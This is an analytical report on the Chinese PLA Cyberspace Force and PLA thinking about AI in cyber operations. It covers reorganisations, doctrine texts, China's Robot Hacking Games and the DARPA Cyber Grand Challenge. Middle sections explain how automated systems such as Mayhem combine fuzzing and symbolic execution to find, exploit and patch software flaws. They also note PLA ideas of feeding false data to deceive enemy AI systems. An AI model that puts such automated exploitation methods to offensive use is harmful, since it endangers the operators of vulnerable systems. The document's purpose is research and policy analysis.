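# The PLA Cyberspace Force and Chinese military thinking on AI in cyber operations

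## What the Cyberspace Force is and how to read PLA writing about it

The Cyberspace Force (网络空间部队) is an arm of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party. It spies through computer networks and attacks them. It also carries out electronic warfare, such as jamming radio and radar, and some psychological warfare. It became a separate arm on 19 April 2024 and answers directly to the Central Military Commission, the body chaired by Xi Jinping that commands the PLA.

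It is hard to tell from outside whether the force uses AI, and for what. Satellites can count missile silos but not software, the force's units go by five-digit cover numbers, and the PLA publishes no inventory of its cyber tools. Much of the work relies on vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that let an outsider make a program do what its owner did not intend. An exploit is a means of taking advantage of a vulnerability, and a patch is a change that removes it. Defenders who catch an intruder may recover the exploit and sometimes identify the operator, but they can rarely tell from the code whether a person or a machine found the flaw. Outsiders therefore work from job advertisements, tenders, patents and what PLA officers write about future war. A tender shows what a unit wanted to buy and an essay shows what its author expects, but neither shows what the force has used.

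### From the Third Department to a separate arm

Until 2015, the Third Department of the PLA's General Staff handled electronic intelligence and reconnaissance through computer networks, while the Fourth Department handled electronic warfare and cyber attack, according to Dahm's *A Disturbance in the Force* (2024). The division was awkward because spying on a network and sabotaging it require much the same access. In December 2015, Xi created the Strategic Support Force, a service for space, cyber and electronic warfare. Its Network Systems Department took in the Third and Fourth Departments and parts of the Second Department, which handled intelligence. Dahm estimates that the whole service may have had 200,000 to 250,000 people, but that includes space and communications troops and doesn't show how many people worked on cyber operations.

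The April 2024 reorganisation abolished the Strategic Support Force. Its space department became the Aerospace Force, its Network Systems Department became the Cyberspace Force, and its communications branch rose in rank to become the Information Support Force. The PLA now has four services (the army, navy, air force and Rocket Force) and four "arms" (these three new forces and an existing logistics force). The US Defense Department was already calling the Network Systems Department the "Cyberspace Force" in its 2023 report on the Chinese military.

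Wu Qian, the defence ministry's spokesman, gave the Cyberspace Force's aims as "reinforcing national cyber border defense, promptly detecting and countering network intrusions" and upholding China's sovereignty and information security online, according to CGTN's *China calls Information Support Force 'brand-new strategic arm' of PLA* (2024). The state broadcaster's report of the briefing does not mention offensive operations, which outside analysts regard as a large part of the force's work.

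PLA sources have not explained why Xi dissolved the Strategic Support Force, which he had founded only eight years before. Wuthnow (2025), in *A New Step in China's Military Reform*, calls its creation the only military reform of the Xi era that the leadership has overturned. The analysts John Costello and Joe McReynolds had suggested that the service was an incubator for new space and cyber forces that had since matured, and that corruption may have hastened its end. Wuthnow, a researcher at the US National Defense University, doubts both ideas. He argues that the PLA has never set up a major headquarters as a temporary arrangement, and that the logistics force managed without an incubator. He also points out that the service's last commander, Ju Qiansheng, disappeared from view in 2023 but later reappeared without charges, and that the Rocket Force survived worse scandals. He thinks the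 service had become a "bureaucratic nuisance", an extra layer of management over space and cyber staffs who continued to work separately. It may also have left Xi uninformed about the balloon that the United States shot down in February 2023.

*New Frontiers in China's Military Organisation* (2025), from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, gives corruption more weight. It argues that direct control lets the Commission watch procurement more closely because no service commander sits in between. It also calls the Strategic Support Force a failed experiment, an assumption Dahm had warned against. Takshashila and Wuthnow agree about the silos, and a Japanese defence ministry institute had described overlapping, walled-off functions in the force's space and network departments before the reorganisation, in its report for 2022. The management explanation is therefore the best supported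 of the three, though it still comes from outside observers.

### The structure, and how much of it is inference

The main open source on the force's internal structure is Costello (2025), *The Cyberspace Force*, which pieces together its layout from thousands of recruitment notices, purchasing documents, academic papers and news reports. It describes five regional Technical Reconnaissance Bases, headquartered in Nanjing, Guangzhou, Chengdu, Shenyang and Beijing. "Technical reconnaissance" is the PLA's term for intercepting signals and collecting intelligence through networks. Each base roughly matches one of the PLA's five theatre commands, the joint headquarters that would run a war in their region, and supports it with intelligence. But the bases answer to the Cyberspace Force rather than to the theatre commands. Costello suspects this arrangement is meant to stop the theatres from becoming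 rival centres of power.

A sixth organisation, the Cyberspace Operations Base in Beijing, is in charge of offensive work across the country. Costello divides its work into cyber warfare, electronic warfare, psychological warfare, and research and development. The research units look for vulnerabilities, break encryption and find ways around security products. This research is nominally for defence, but Costello points out that it also supplies attackers with tools and exploits. The base also oversees part of the 56th Research Institute, which developed the Sunway processors used in one of China's best-known supercomputers.

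Before the reforms, the Third Department, the Fourth Department, the services and the military regions each searched for vulnerabilities and built tools separately. Costello argues that a single base lets them share this work, which reduces the resources each operation needs. An AI system that found software flaws automatically would be more useful to the consolidated force than to the separate organisations, because every unit could use each flaw it found. Costello does not report that the base has such a system.

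Some parts of this account are better supported than others. Unit numbers, addresses and base names come from documents that the PLA or its contractors wrote for practical reasons, and there is little reason to doubt them. Costello is less certain about the rank of the regional bases, qualified with "appears", and the fate of several older bureaus, qualified with "likely". Many of the notices date from 2017 to early 2024, so Costello's study also relies on the assumption that the structure passed largely intact from the Strategic Support Force to the new arm. Costello treats "Information Technology Force" as one of several aliases of the Cyberspace Operations Base, while Wuthnow describes an Information Technology Force as a separate component alongside the space and cyber forces. Costello also claims that the base is probably a critical factor in the growing skill and discipline of PLA hackers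 over the past decade. That claim rests mainly on timing, and the 2015 agreement between Xi and President Obama on restraining cyber operations, which Costello also mentions, dates from the same period.

According to the Takshashila Institution, in the second half of 2024 the Cyberspace Force sought specialist officers in fields such as computer science and cryptography from China's leading universities and from foreign ones in the world's top 200. It excluded people with online or adult-education degrees. The force also has its own Information Engineering University, with schools of cryptography and cyberspace security.

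### The parade of September 2025

The force marched and showed equipment at a parade for the first time on 3 September 2025, in Beijing, at the 80th anniversary of the end of the Second World War. State media reported four types of equipment, but Jamestown Foundation's *Cyberspace Force Equipment at the 2025 Military Parade* counted six in the live broadcast: a relay system that uses drones to connect front-line units, a vehicle for monitoring the radio spectrum, three kinds of jamming vehicle (one of which also does reconnaissance), and a vehicle that probably serves as a communications node. The paper inferred these functions from antennas, cooling units and resemblance to vehicles at earlier parades.

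The article takes the gap between four and six as deliberate misinformation. That seems unlikely, because all six vehicles appeared on live television, and the official count may have grouped similar trucks. The article also infers that the force is primarily responsible for battlefield communications and jamming. The force does do this work, and it set up communications in Tibet after an earthquake in January 2025. But a parade can only show equipment such as trucks, and a team that breaks into foreign networks from an office in Wuhan has none to display. The six vehicles also offer no evidence either way about AI.

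### Its neighbours

The Cyberspace Force is most easily confused with the Information Support Force, which runs the PLA's own networks and supplies data to commanders. Analysts disagree about who protects those networks. Wuthnow assigns their defence to the Information Support Force and leaves attack and electronic warfare to the Cyberspace Force. Dahm, writing a week after the reorganisation, thought the Information Support Force might coordinate defence. The Takshashila Institution assigns protection to the Cyberspace Force. Wuthnow's account is more convincing, because the communications branch that became the Information Support Force already had a cyber defence mission. Wu's phrase "cyber border defense" could refer to the country's networks rather than the PLA's. The boundaries between the new arms are also still changing. Jamestown Foundation's *PLA Reorganizes Space Information Support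 and Assurance Mission* describes an incomplete transfer of space information work from the Aerospace Force to the Information Support Force. A PLA buyer seeking software that patches flaws automatically may therefore not be buying it for the Cyberspace Force.

The Ministry of State Security (MSS) is a separate, civilian intelligence service that runs its own hacking operations, partly through contractors. Cyber militias are part-time units whose members come from technology companies, universities and similar employers. An intrusion that investigators trace to China may therefore have nothing to do with the PLA. A fairly specific link to a military unit is the exception. In one such case, the United States indicted members of a PLA research institute in February 2020 over the 2017 theft of data from the credit agency Equifax, and Costello places that institute's cyber research in what is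 now the Cyberspace Operations Base.

### Changes at the top in 2026

In June 2026 China's legislature stripped six officers of their seats, including Zhang Minghua of the Cyberspace Force, according to Reuters's *China strips generals, ex-financial regulator, politburo member of lawmaker posts* (2026). The notice gave no reason. Reuters did not state Zhang's position, but Cliffipedia's *People's Liberation Army Cyberspace Force*, a weak source copied from Wikipedia, lists Zhang as commander from April 2024. Losing a seat does not formally mean losing a command, though in recent purges the two have tended to go together. The same notice removed Xu Xueqiang, head of the department that oversees the PLA's weapons development and purchasing.

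The Commission above them has also shrunk. On 28 August 2026 it lost Zhang Youxia, its second-in-command, and Liu Zhenli, who had run its Joint Staff Department. AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026) reported that only two of the original seven members, including Xi, were still active. These losses add weight to Wuthnow's 2025 warning that the Commission lacked technical expertise and would struggle to supervise three new arms in place of one service, and that much would depend on the Joint Staff Department. None of these reports describes a change in the force's structure.

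### Three stages of war and four kinds of text

PLA writers on AI assume that war develops in three stages. Mechanized war depends on engines, armour and firepower. The blog Station HYPO (2025) dates the PLA's emphasis on it to the 1980s, after the 1979 war with Vietnam. Informatized war depends on networks, sensors and data, and the side with better information holds the initiative. Intelligentized war (智能化战争) is the coming stage, in which AI shapes what forces see, how commanders decide and how weapons act. The stages overlap. Takshashila Institution notes that for two decades people have called the PLA "half-mechanised, half-informatised". An army in that condition can publish a lot about intelligentized war long before it can fight that way. Network warfare, the PLA's usual name for operations through computer networks, belongs to the second stage, and PLA writers on AI consider how it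 will change in the third.

How much weight a PLA text deserves depends on who issued it and for whom. Operational regulations rank highest. They tell units how to fight, and outsiders almost never see them. Foreign analysts know, for example, that the Central Military Commission issued a new outline for joint operations in late 2020, but they have not been able to study the text. Defence white papers come next. They are public and carry the government's authority, but they address foreign readers as well as Chinese ones and stay general. The 2019 paper names cyberspace as a key security domain without explaining how the PLA would fight there.

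Textbooks from the military academies rank third. The best known is the *Science of Military Strategy*, which has appeared in several editions. Wuthnow calls the 2017 edition a "doctrinal teaching volume". Officers learn from it, and it reflects what senior scholars at an academy agree on, but it does not contain orders. Signed essays in newspapers such as *PLA Daily* and in military journals rank last and are the most plentiful. Editors vet them, so they stay within what the party tolerates, but an essay may still be an argument for funding, a young researcher's speculation or plain publicity.

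A reader who sees only one account of a statistic could take a PLA officer's argument for new technology as a measurement. For example, Wuthnow cites a PLA senior colonel who wrote that commanders in past wars spent 85 percent of their time processing information and 15 percent on operational questions, and that networked command systems would reverse the ratio. The Takshashila Institution gives the same figures as the result of "empirical studies".

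In American usage, "doctrine" means guidance that a military has officially adopted and trains its forces to follow, so the word fits most of this material only loosely. The PLA's closest equivalent is its operational regulations, which are secret. The material available to outsiders is mostly textbooks and essays, which show the ideas circulating among officers and the arguments that editors will print. An essay on AI in network warfare becomes stronger evidence when its idea reappears in an academy textbook or a white paper, or when a PLA unit tries to buy what it describes.

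## 2016 to 2021: how PLA authors brought AI into network warfare

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the Google-owned laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. In *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), Elsa Kania, then at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, found that the match had prompted high-level PLA seminars. The PLA has little recent combat experience and usually studies other countries' wars, but Kania observed that this time it studied a game. One Chinese commentary likened the Go board to a battlefield and the player to a commander planning a campaign. Influential PLA strategists concluded that AI could take a central part in military decisions.

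The comparison is loose. Both Go players see the whole board and the rules stay fixed, whereas a commander sees only part of the enemy's forces. An intruder in a foreign network may see even less, and the defender can change the software overnight. Kania also found PLA authors who warned that AI was not "all powerful" and said the PLA should apply it selectively.

The other prompt for Chinese interest in military AI was the Third Offset, a strategy that the US Defense Department announced in 2014 to preserve the American military lead with AI, robotics and big data. According to the Hoover Institution, PLA strategists followed it from the start, and US leaders adopted it because China and Russia were catching up. The PLA had struggled to keep up when information technology changed warfare, and Kania describes its fear of another "generational gap".

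China's leaders soon endorsed the idea. The national AI plan of July 2017 listed command decisions, military simulation and defence equipment among the uses of AI. That October, Xi told the Party Congress that the PLA should speed up intelligentization, according to *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who ran the Central Military Commission's science and technology body, warned, "Whoever doesn't disrupt will be disrupted!"

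The concept of intelligentized warfare appeared in a Chinese defence white paper in July 2019. The previous white paper, in 2015, had described war as moving towards informatization. The 2019 paper described war as "evolving in form towards informatized warfare, and intelligentized warfare is on the horizon". *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, a 2022 article by Iida from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, makes this comparison. The new wording, which does not mention network warfare, gave the concept the government's authority but placed it in the future, and the PLA was still officially preparing for informatized war.

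### Li Minghai's essay of 2018

Li Minghai (2018) linked AI and network warfare in the title of a *Global Times* article, *用智能化应对网络空间战* ("Meeting cyberspace war with intelligentization"). Li was then deputy director of a war and crisis training centre at the PLA's National Defense University.

Li begins with American strategy documents that had presented the United States as a victim of cyberattacks. He treats this as a pretext and says the United States started cyber warfare, is the strongest at it and wants to extend its lead. He then argues that war is moving from a contest over networks to one over data and finally knowledge, in which the side that best understands itself and its enemy wins. For the US military, winning that contest depends on controlling cyberspace. Because the Third Offset would embed AI in American battle networks, Li argues that the PLA must "overtake on the bend",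 a driving metaphor for passing a rival when conditions change. He warns that misjudging the technology could cause a national security crisis.

Li makes three proposals for the PLA. The first is to use AI to support command, partly because machines lack human weaknesses. The second is to remove people from the sequence from finding a target to checking that it has been destroyed, and to use AI to influence what people think, which he calls "cultural cold war" and "political genetic modification". The third is to build equipment that combines the precision of machines with human creativity.

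None of the three proposals describes a network operation, and an air force officer could have made them with few changes. The essay moves from American cyber power to AI in general without explaining the connection, which is presumably that a military that commands through AI-enabled networks will outpace one that does not. The essay is good evidence that PLA writers saw the United States as the leader to catch, but weak evidence that they had any plan to use AI in hacking.

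### From reconnaissance to attacks on algorithms

More specific ideas are scattered through other essays, research papers and patents. They cover most of the steps in a network operation, though unevenly.

Network warfare begins with reconnaissance, which means learning which machines an adversary runs, how they connect and who uses them. This produces more material than people can read. Scholars at the Information Engineering University, the cyber force's own academy, wrote about using data analysis to inform commanders of information operations, according to Kania. She sees big-data methods as a way to search very large collections of information. Stolen documents and intercepted speech also need translating and transcribing. Chinese security bodies were using AI for translation, a modest application, and not only writing about it. The MSS and the PLA's former Shenyang Military Region had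 used a machine-translation system called NiuTrans, and the speech-recognition company iFlytek was apparently working with the PLA on a voice module.

The choice of targets raises the question of how much authority to give a machine. Yuan Yun and two co-authors, from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, answered it in the PLA's newspaper in April 2019. As Iida summarises their essay, they divided command into three levels:

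- In tactical decisions, such as selecting a target and permitting an attack, AI reacts much faster than people, and authority is already passing to it.
- In planning a campaign, commanders could hand over part of the work, including some selection of targets.
- In strategic decisions, such as when to start or end a war, people must keep the final say.

As an exception at the tactical level, they said people should command directly in politically sensitive cases, for special objectives and in complex environments. That exception could cover much of offensive network warfare. A small team can break into a foreign electricity grid, but the decision to damage the grid is hardly tactical.

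PLA authors published less about the attack itself. Kania judged that the PLA wanted AI to increase the scale of offensive cyber operations. Her most relevant evidence was a patent held by the former General Staff's 54th Research Institute, by then part of the Strategic Support Force. The patent was for finding vulnerabilities by "fuzzing", which means feeding a program large numbers of unusual inputs and watching for failures. She noted that attackers or defenders could use the method. Fuzzing doesn't require machine learning, so the patent is evidence of interest in automation but not necessarily in AI. The Robot Hacking Games, competitions between automated hacking systems that began in China in 2017, are also evidence of interest in automation.

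Defence received more attention. Yuan and colleagues wrote that AI should have command authority in network, air and missile defence because people react too slowly. The Information Engineering University had developed ways to use machine learning to detect floods of hostile traffic, and big-data analysis to detect long-running intrusions. A different 54th Research Institute, part of the state-owned electronics group CETC, patented a way to detect intrusions using deep neural networks. This detection research was close to ordinary commercial security work. In a 2019 essay that Iida describes, Li Minghai went further, speculating about a "cloud brain" that would link scattered units, rebuild its network after a cyberattack and keep making decisions.

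Finally, an army that relies on AI gives its enemy something new to attack. Li Shihua, Zhang Zhichang and Cao Xinhu, writing in PLA Daily (2021), predicted "data deception" and "algorithm" warfare as ways to counter intelligentized forces, but did not explain either term. Deception of this kind generally involves feeding a system false data so that it produces wrong results. Dong Jianmin, another PLA commentator whom Iida cites, wrote in 2019 of controlling an enemy's command centre through computer code. These ideas extend one in the PLA's 2013 strategy textbook, which described cyberattacks that would paralyse an enemy's chain of command.

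The same methods would work against the PLA's own AI. Li Shihua and his co-authors do not draw that conclusion, but they warn that AI systems are full of "black boxes" whose results nobody can explain, and that risk grows as machines become more autonomous. They also call cyberspace a core domain of intelligentized operations, where the contest will focus on network attack and defence and on controlling public opinion.

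### The argument from speed

PLA authors most often justify AI by speed. The usual measure is the OODA loop, the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting that the US Air Force colonel John Boyd described. The essay in PLA Daily gives its length in five wars:

| War | Length of the cycle | Change from the previous war |
|---|---|---|
| Gulf War, 1991 | about 3 days | |
| Kosovo, 1999 | about 3 hours | 24 times shorter |
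| Afghanistan, 2001 | 19 minutes | about 9 times shorter |
| Iraq, 2003 | 10 minutes | about half |
| Nagorno-Karabakh, 2020 | almost simultaneous | no figure |

The argument is that the cycle has shrunk from days to almost nothing, and that better sensors and faster weapons will compress it further. A commander who relies on experience alone will then be too slow, so machines must take over part of the work. Kania reports that some PLA thinkers extend this argument to a battlefield "singularity", at which people can no longer follow the fighting. Commanders would then be "on the loop", supervising machines without approving each decision. The 2021 essay is more cautious and mostly lists the difficulties that speed creates.

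The figures are weak evidence for the conclusion, even in conventional war. The essay doesn't give a source or explain what each figure measures. The time needed to plan an air campaign is not comparable with the time one drone needs to hit a vehicle. The largest reductions had come by 2003, before modern machine learning. Satellites, data links and precision weapons are a more likely explanation, and PLA writers classify those as part of informatized war. The essay attributes the near-simultaneity of 2020 to drones that combined reconnaissance and strike, but putting the sensor and the weapon on one aircraft saves time even if a person makes every decision.

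None of the five figures comes from a cyber operation, where preparation usually takes most of the time. Before attacking, operators must learn what software the target runs, find a vulnerability, get in, reach the machine they intend to attack and avoid detection. This can take months. If it takes six months and a commander then needs an hour to approve the attack, cutting the approval to one second would shorten the operation by about 0.02%.

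Speed does matter in some cases. Malicious code can spread through a network in minutes, so a defender may gain a lot from responding automatically. This supports Yuan's choice of network defence as a task for machines. Timing also matters when a cyberattack has to coincide with a missile strike, or when attackers hope to use a flaw before victims patch it. Kania cites the "speed of cyber operations" as a reason AI could help with command, which is right for these cases but too broad for network warfare as a whole.

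A better argument for AI on the offensive side is that it could save labour. Software that searches for vulnerabilities and maps networks could shorten the months of preparation, or let the same staff prepare many operations at once. The decision-cycle figures are irrelevant to this argument, but the 2021 essay's recommendation that forces place resources in advance and shape the battlefield so that brief opportunities open when needed fits it. In network warfare, that would mean gaining access before a conflict begins.

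### What Kania inferred about the cyber force

Kania is most definite about the PLA's intentions, writing that it "evidently seeks" to use AI to defend important military networks, enlarge the effects of cyberattacks and inform command in cyber warfare. She is less definite about the Strategic Support Force, where she writes that research on big data and machine learning "could become" an enabler of future advances. The research she cites consists of the university's detection methods and the fuzzing patent, which show that people were working on the problem, mostly on defense.

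She listed the limits of her evidence. She could not identify a formal PLA strategy for AI. Its officers had no agreed theory of AI in warfare, and technical officers probably saw the subject differently from operational commanders. Some research would not appear in open sources, and she could not judge how sophisticated the reported advances were. She also expected the services to invoke intelligentization when they competed for funding.

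Kania thought that the PLA's habit of centralising command could make it either more or less willing to delegate to machines. Senior officers who distrust their subordinates might welcome a machine that lets them bypass people. But leaders who keep close control of strategic capabilities might refuse to delegate to a machine, and she gave the example of the Strategic Support Force, which was under the Commission's direct control. Party loyalty is a further complication, as when the Chinese company Tencent shut down two chatbots in 2017 after they criticised the party. The Commission has controlled the cyber troops more directly since 2024, which if anything makes it more likely to be reluctant to delegate offensive operations.

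Kania and Costello later studied the Strategic Support Force together. They thought it might become an important source of innovation for the PLA, but were unsure which of its units had inherited the Fourth Department's offensive cyber work or how those units would coordinate their targets with the Network Systems Department. Because responsibility for attack was so unclear from outside, outside analysts could not confidently describe how AI would fit into it.

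Iida counts Kania's 2017 report, and her June 2019 testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, among the pioneering studies of the subject. Iida worked from PLA newspapers and journals, mostly from 2018 to 2020, and also found no consensus on how to divide decisions between people and AI. PLA authors had not even settled on a name for shared decision-making. Kania's caveat is more convincing because Iida reached the same conclusion from later texts. However, Kania's 2017 findings describe the Cyberspace Force's predecessor, and some of the organisations she names have since come under different control.

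### Adopted doctrine or aspiration

Mayer (2025) makes the boldest claim for the concept's standing in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, calling the National Defense University's 2020 edition of the *Science of Military Strategy* a "decisive doctrinal turn" that makes intelligentized war the dominant model of future conflict. In Mayer's reading, the textbook commits the PLA to AI, autonomy, big data and operations against the enemy's thinking. Mayer does not expect a quick advantage, because of export controls on advanced chips and a rigid command culture, and describes the textbook as a bet that China can close the gap by taking more risks.

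Mayer quotes no passage from the textbook on intelligentized war. The essay cites an article by the political scientist Taylor Fravel for the claim that the textbook presents AI as a way to speed up centralised decisions, and a 2024 Chinese journal article for the idea that the PLA treats human-level AI as an extension of intelligentization. The word "turn" is also doubtful, because Kania noted in 2017 that several authoritative texts from the Academy of Military Science already alluded to the concept. The 2020 edition may have made the idea standard teaching for officers, but a textbook does not have the force of an order, so "codified" overstates the evidence.

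There is a stronger case for calling intelligentized war an aspiration. The white paper described it as on the horizon. PLA authors disagreed about whether it would be a revolution or only the highest stage of informatized war, and Iida traces the split to different guesses about how fast AI would improve. Much of the vocabulary was also American, including the OODA loop, the distinction between people "in" and "on" the loop, and the network-centric warfare in Li Minghai's essay. PLA thinkers also studied Deep Green, a US research programme of the 2000s meant to predict how a battle would develop and offer commanders options.

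Borrowed ideas can still guide real programmes, and Iida found no PLA author who expected AI to have only a minor effect. But militaries can also develop ideas before they have the equipment to use them. Kania recalls that the Soviet Union was the first to see how information technology would transform war, while the United States led in the technology itself. In February 2024 Stokes (2024), also of CNAS, told the same congressional commission that China's military uses of AI were still "shrouded in secrecy". That July, in CNAS's *How AI is changing warfare* (2024), Stokes judged that none of the PLA's weapons appeared to have meaningful autonomy from AI. Weapons are easier to observe than hacking software, so this judgement is weaker evidence about the Cyberspace Force than about the rest of the PLA.

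## 2017 to 2022: competitions and research to automate attack and defence

On 4 August 2016, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a hacking tournament in Las Vegas in which only machines could compete. It was the first big public test of whether machines could take over the skilled work of network warfare. According to DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, more than 100 teams entered and seven reached the final, where their systems attacked one another on a network with no outside connection. Mayhem, a system from ForAllSecure, a company that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had founded, won the $2 million first prize.

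Each system received programs it had never seen, in the compiled form that computers run, without the source code that people write. It had to find flaws in them, prove the flaws by attacking its rivals' copies, and supply repaired versions of its own. Under the rules in LegitBS's *2016 DEF CON CTF Final Scores* (2016), a repaired program went offline for one round, and every rival could then download it to copy it or look for new flaws. A team also lost points if its repair slowed the program down or broke it. The final ran for 96 rounds in a little over nine hours, according to the archive in Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*. Mayhem won even though it did nothing for about the last 30 rounds, because data was reaching it too slowly. This led the blogger fuzyll to ask, in *The Only Winning Move*, whether doing nothing had been the best strategy.

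Mayhem then entered the annual contest for human hackers at the DEF CON conference, against 14 of the world's best teams. Mike Walker, who ran the challenge for DARPA, said that any result except last place "would be shocking" (DARPA, 2016). Mayhem came last with 72,047 points. The team just above it had 73,368 and the winners had 113,555. Dakota Cary reports in *Robot Hacking Games* (2021), a study for CSET, that Mayhem led two of the human teams for a while before they overtook it. The rules gave Mayhem some help, because the organisers had adopted the format of the machine contest, with its specially written programs and stripped-down operating system.

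Xu Guibao, a senior manager at a think tank under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, called Mayhem's brief lead the "AlphaGo incident in the field of cybersecurity". The comparison overstates Mayhem's success, since AlphaGo won four games out of five and Mayhem lost to all 14 teams. But Xu was influential, having been lead author of a national AI plan in 2015. In a 2017 article, Xu urged China to speed up work on "autonomous repair and offensive and defensive robots", meaning software like Mayhem. Cary believes the national AI plan of July 2017 took up this advice, though the line Cary quotes from the plan calls only for more research on AI and cybersecurity. Huawei also phoned and emailed some of the American researchers after the contest, hoping to acquire their technology, according to CyberScoop's *Huawei tried to acquire technology from the winners*.

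### How the machines find and fix flaws

A fuzzer feeds a program random inputs until it crashes, and a good one keeps the inputs that reach new parts of the program and varies those further. Fuzzing is fast, but it is unlikely to trigger a crash that depends on a precise input. If a program crashes only when four bytes of a file hold one exact value, a random guess has a 1 in 2³² chance of being right, or about one in 4.3 billion. At a thousand guesses a second, finding that value takes about 50 days on average.

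Symbolic execution avoids the guessing by treating the input as an unknown, like *x* in algebra. It records the condition at each point where the program branches, which in the example might be "*x* equals 305,419,896". A solver then works out an input that meets all the conditions, here in a single step. The difficulty is that every independent yes/no branch doubles the number of paths through the program, so 40 branches give 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion. Following them all at a thousand a second would take about 35 years.

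ForAllSecure therefore ran both methods together and let them exchange promising inputs through a shared database, as its founder David Brumley explained in a blog post that Defense One (2016) quoted. In the example, the solver would supply the four bytes and the fuzzer would keep them fixed while it varied the rest of the file. In *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy*, Brumley (2018) credits fuzzing with 67 percent of the flaws Mayhem found in the contest and symbolic execution with 33 percent. Those shares understate the contribution of symbolic execution, because it often led the fuzzer to the right part of the program.

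Next the system has to sort the crashes, since one flaw can cause hundreds of them. Brumley's team ran Mayhem on 37,391 free programs from the Debian collection and got 2.6 million crashes from 13,875 flaws. The run produced only 250 exploits that would have let an attacker run commands on the machine, because many crashes stop a program without giving an outsider control over it.

Mayhem repaired a program by adding general protections and a specific check where the flaw occurred. It then replayed test inputs to make sure that the program still worked. If a repair slowed the program by more than 5 percent, Mayhem might keep the flawed version despite the risk of attack. That risk is reasonable in a competition, but few people who run a hospital or a power station would let a machine take it. The finalists as a group repaired versions of famous flaws such as Heartbleed in under five minutes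 but missed many others, according to slides from a 2017 talk at the summer school ISSISP.

Whether any of this was AI depends on the definition. Cary says in an endnote that neither the American systems nor the Chinese ones that followed used machine learning. They worked through reasoning steps their designers had prescribed. Chinese authors tend to use the term more broadly. In *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Cyberspace Security Defense* (2021), Jia, Fang and colleagues count symbolic reasoning as one of the three schools of AI, alongside neural networks and systems that learn from feedback.

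### The Robot Hacking Games

China held its first contest of this kind in Wuhan in late 2017. The organisers copied DARPA's event, down to the coloured lights on the server racks, and set the same tasks of finding, exploiting and patching flaws. The contest drew 22 teams, three of them foreign, and the PLA's National University of Defense Technology won. One Chinese team just copied code that an American contestant had published, according to a person Cary interviewed.

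Cary writes that the university beat a finalist from DARPA's contest. But according to the endnotes, the American team, from the University of California, Riverside, did not compete under the name of any DARPA contestant, and someone who had taken part in DARPA's event probably led it. The win therefore shows that a PLA university could build a working system by 2017, but it is poor evidence of how that system compared with Mayhem.

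More importantly, Cary identifies who ran the later contests. An MSS bureau and the education ministry jointly oversaw the first three. In 2019 the PLA's Information Engineering University and the national internet regulator oversaw the third Qiangwang Cup, a contest for students. The university is the cyber force's academy, so this is the closest link between the contests and the PLA's hackers. In 2021 a laboratory under the PLA's Equipment Development Department managed the Zongheng Cup. Cary infers that the laboratory belongs to that department from the affiliations in a 2015 research paper, and assumes that the PLA's reforms did not split up the institute concerned.

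Cary reads the change as a sign of growing military interest, and argues that running the contests lets the PLA pick out the best tools and people. That is plausible, but the PLA was not the only newcomer. A 2018 government notice had encouraged ministries to promote hacking contests, and in *Capture the (red) flag*, Cary and Benincasa (2024) later counted 54 annual contests, with sponsors across the government. One of the largest, the Ministry of Public Security's Wangding Cup, includes a Robot Hacking Game. Cary also suggests that the MSS may have moved its research in-house. If so, its absence from the later contests is weak evidence that it had lost interest.

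Each side in the Zongheng Cup consisted of two people and an automated system, whereas earlier games had pitted machines against machines. Brumley's experience supports this arrangement. During the 2016 contest, a human team suspected a line of code but could not work out how to exploit it, and Mayhem produced the exploit in a fraction of a second. People are better at deciding where to look and at inventing new kinds of attack, whereas a machine searches only for the kinds of flaw its designers have specified. DARPA had started a programme on the same idea, so the PLA was not ahead here.

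Winners received about $50,000, compared with $250,000 in private contests. Cary argues that political pressure makes up for the small prizes, because a university or company that ignored a party priority would look disloyal. The chief executive of the security company Qihoo 360 called automated flaw-finding an "Assassin's Mace" for China, an old term for a weapon that lets a weaker side beat a stronger one. But Qihoo 360 runs a government-backed centre for military and civilian cybersecurity work, so its chief had reason to talk up the technology. Cary found that nobody had yet assembled a complete system that could find, exploit and patch flaws in ordinary software. The parts were improving separately in both China and the United States.

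### Defence: the "knowledge brain" and mimic systems

Chinese researchers put at least as much work into defence as into attack. In 2021 the journal of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, which advises the government, published two papers from the same consulting project, one on attack and one on defence. The papers are engineers' recommendations, not PLA plans.

In *AI-Enabled Cyberspace Attacks*, Fang, Shi and colleagues (2021) forecast self-directing floods of hostile traffic, convincing fake messages, and malicious code that selects its targets precisely. Further ahead, they expect attacks that adapt to their surroundings, cooperate and evolve. They want China to build "equivalent capabilities", which means attack as well as defence. They also call for more testing against live opponents to make the technology practical soon, which implies that they did not consider it practical in 2021.

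In the defence paper, Jia and colleagues cite Mayhem's brief lead over two human teams as the start of a new era. The paper is about a weakness in intrusion detection. Software that compares traffic with known patterns is good at catching a single step, such as an attempt to use a known flaw. But a patient intruder spreads the steps over weeks and many machines, so no step looks alarming on its own.

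Their remedy is a "knowledge brain", a large database that links flaws, programs, machines and attacks, and records when and where each link held. If a machine runs a flawed program without the patch, the system infers that the machine is open to attack. It then compares incoming alerts with the sequences that known attacks follow. For example, attackers might typically break in, steal a password and then copy files. If the sensors report only the break-in and the copying, the system can infer the theft and warn of a single connected attack. The risk is that it will also combine unrelated events into an attack that never happened. Jia and colleagues suggest checking the results against simulated attacks, but they report no results of their own. They quote only one detection rate, over 85 percent, which is for a system from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a start-up.

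Mimic defence has closer ties to the PLA and needs no AI. Wu Jiangxing, a member of the Academy, proposed it in 2008, and a national technology programme made it a priority in 2016. Cary and Benincasa describe the principle as randomness plus redundancy. A mimic system runs several differently built versions of the same service, sends each request to all of them and accepts the answer that most versions give. It also swaps versions in and out unpredictably. An exploit usually depends on the details of one version, so a compromised version's answer will differ from the rest and expose the attack.

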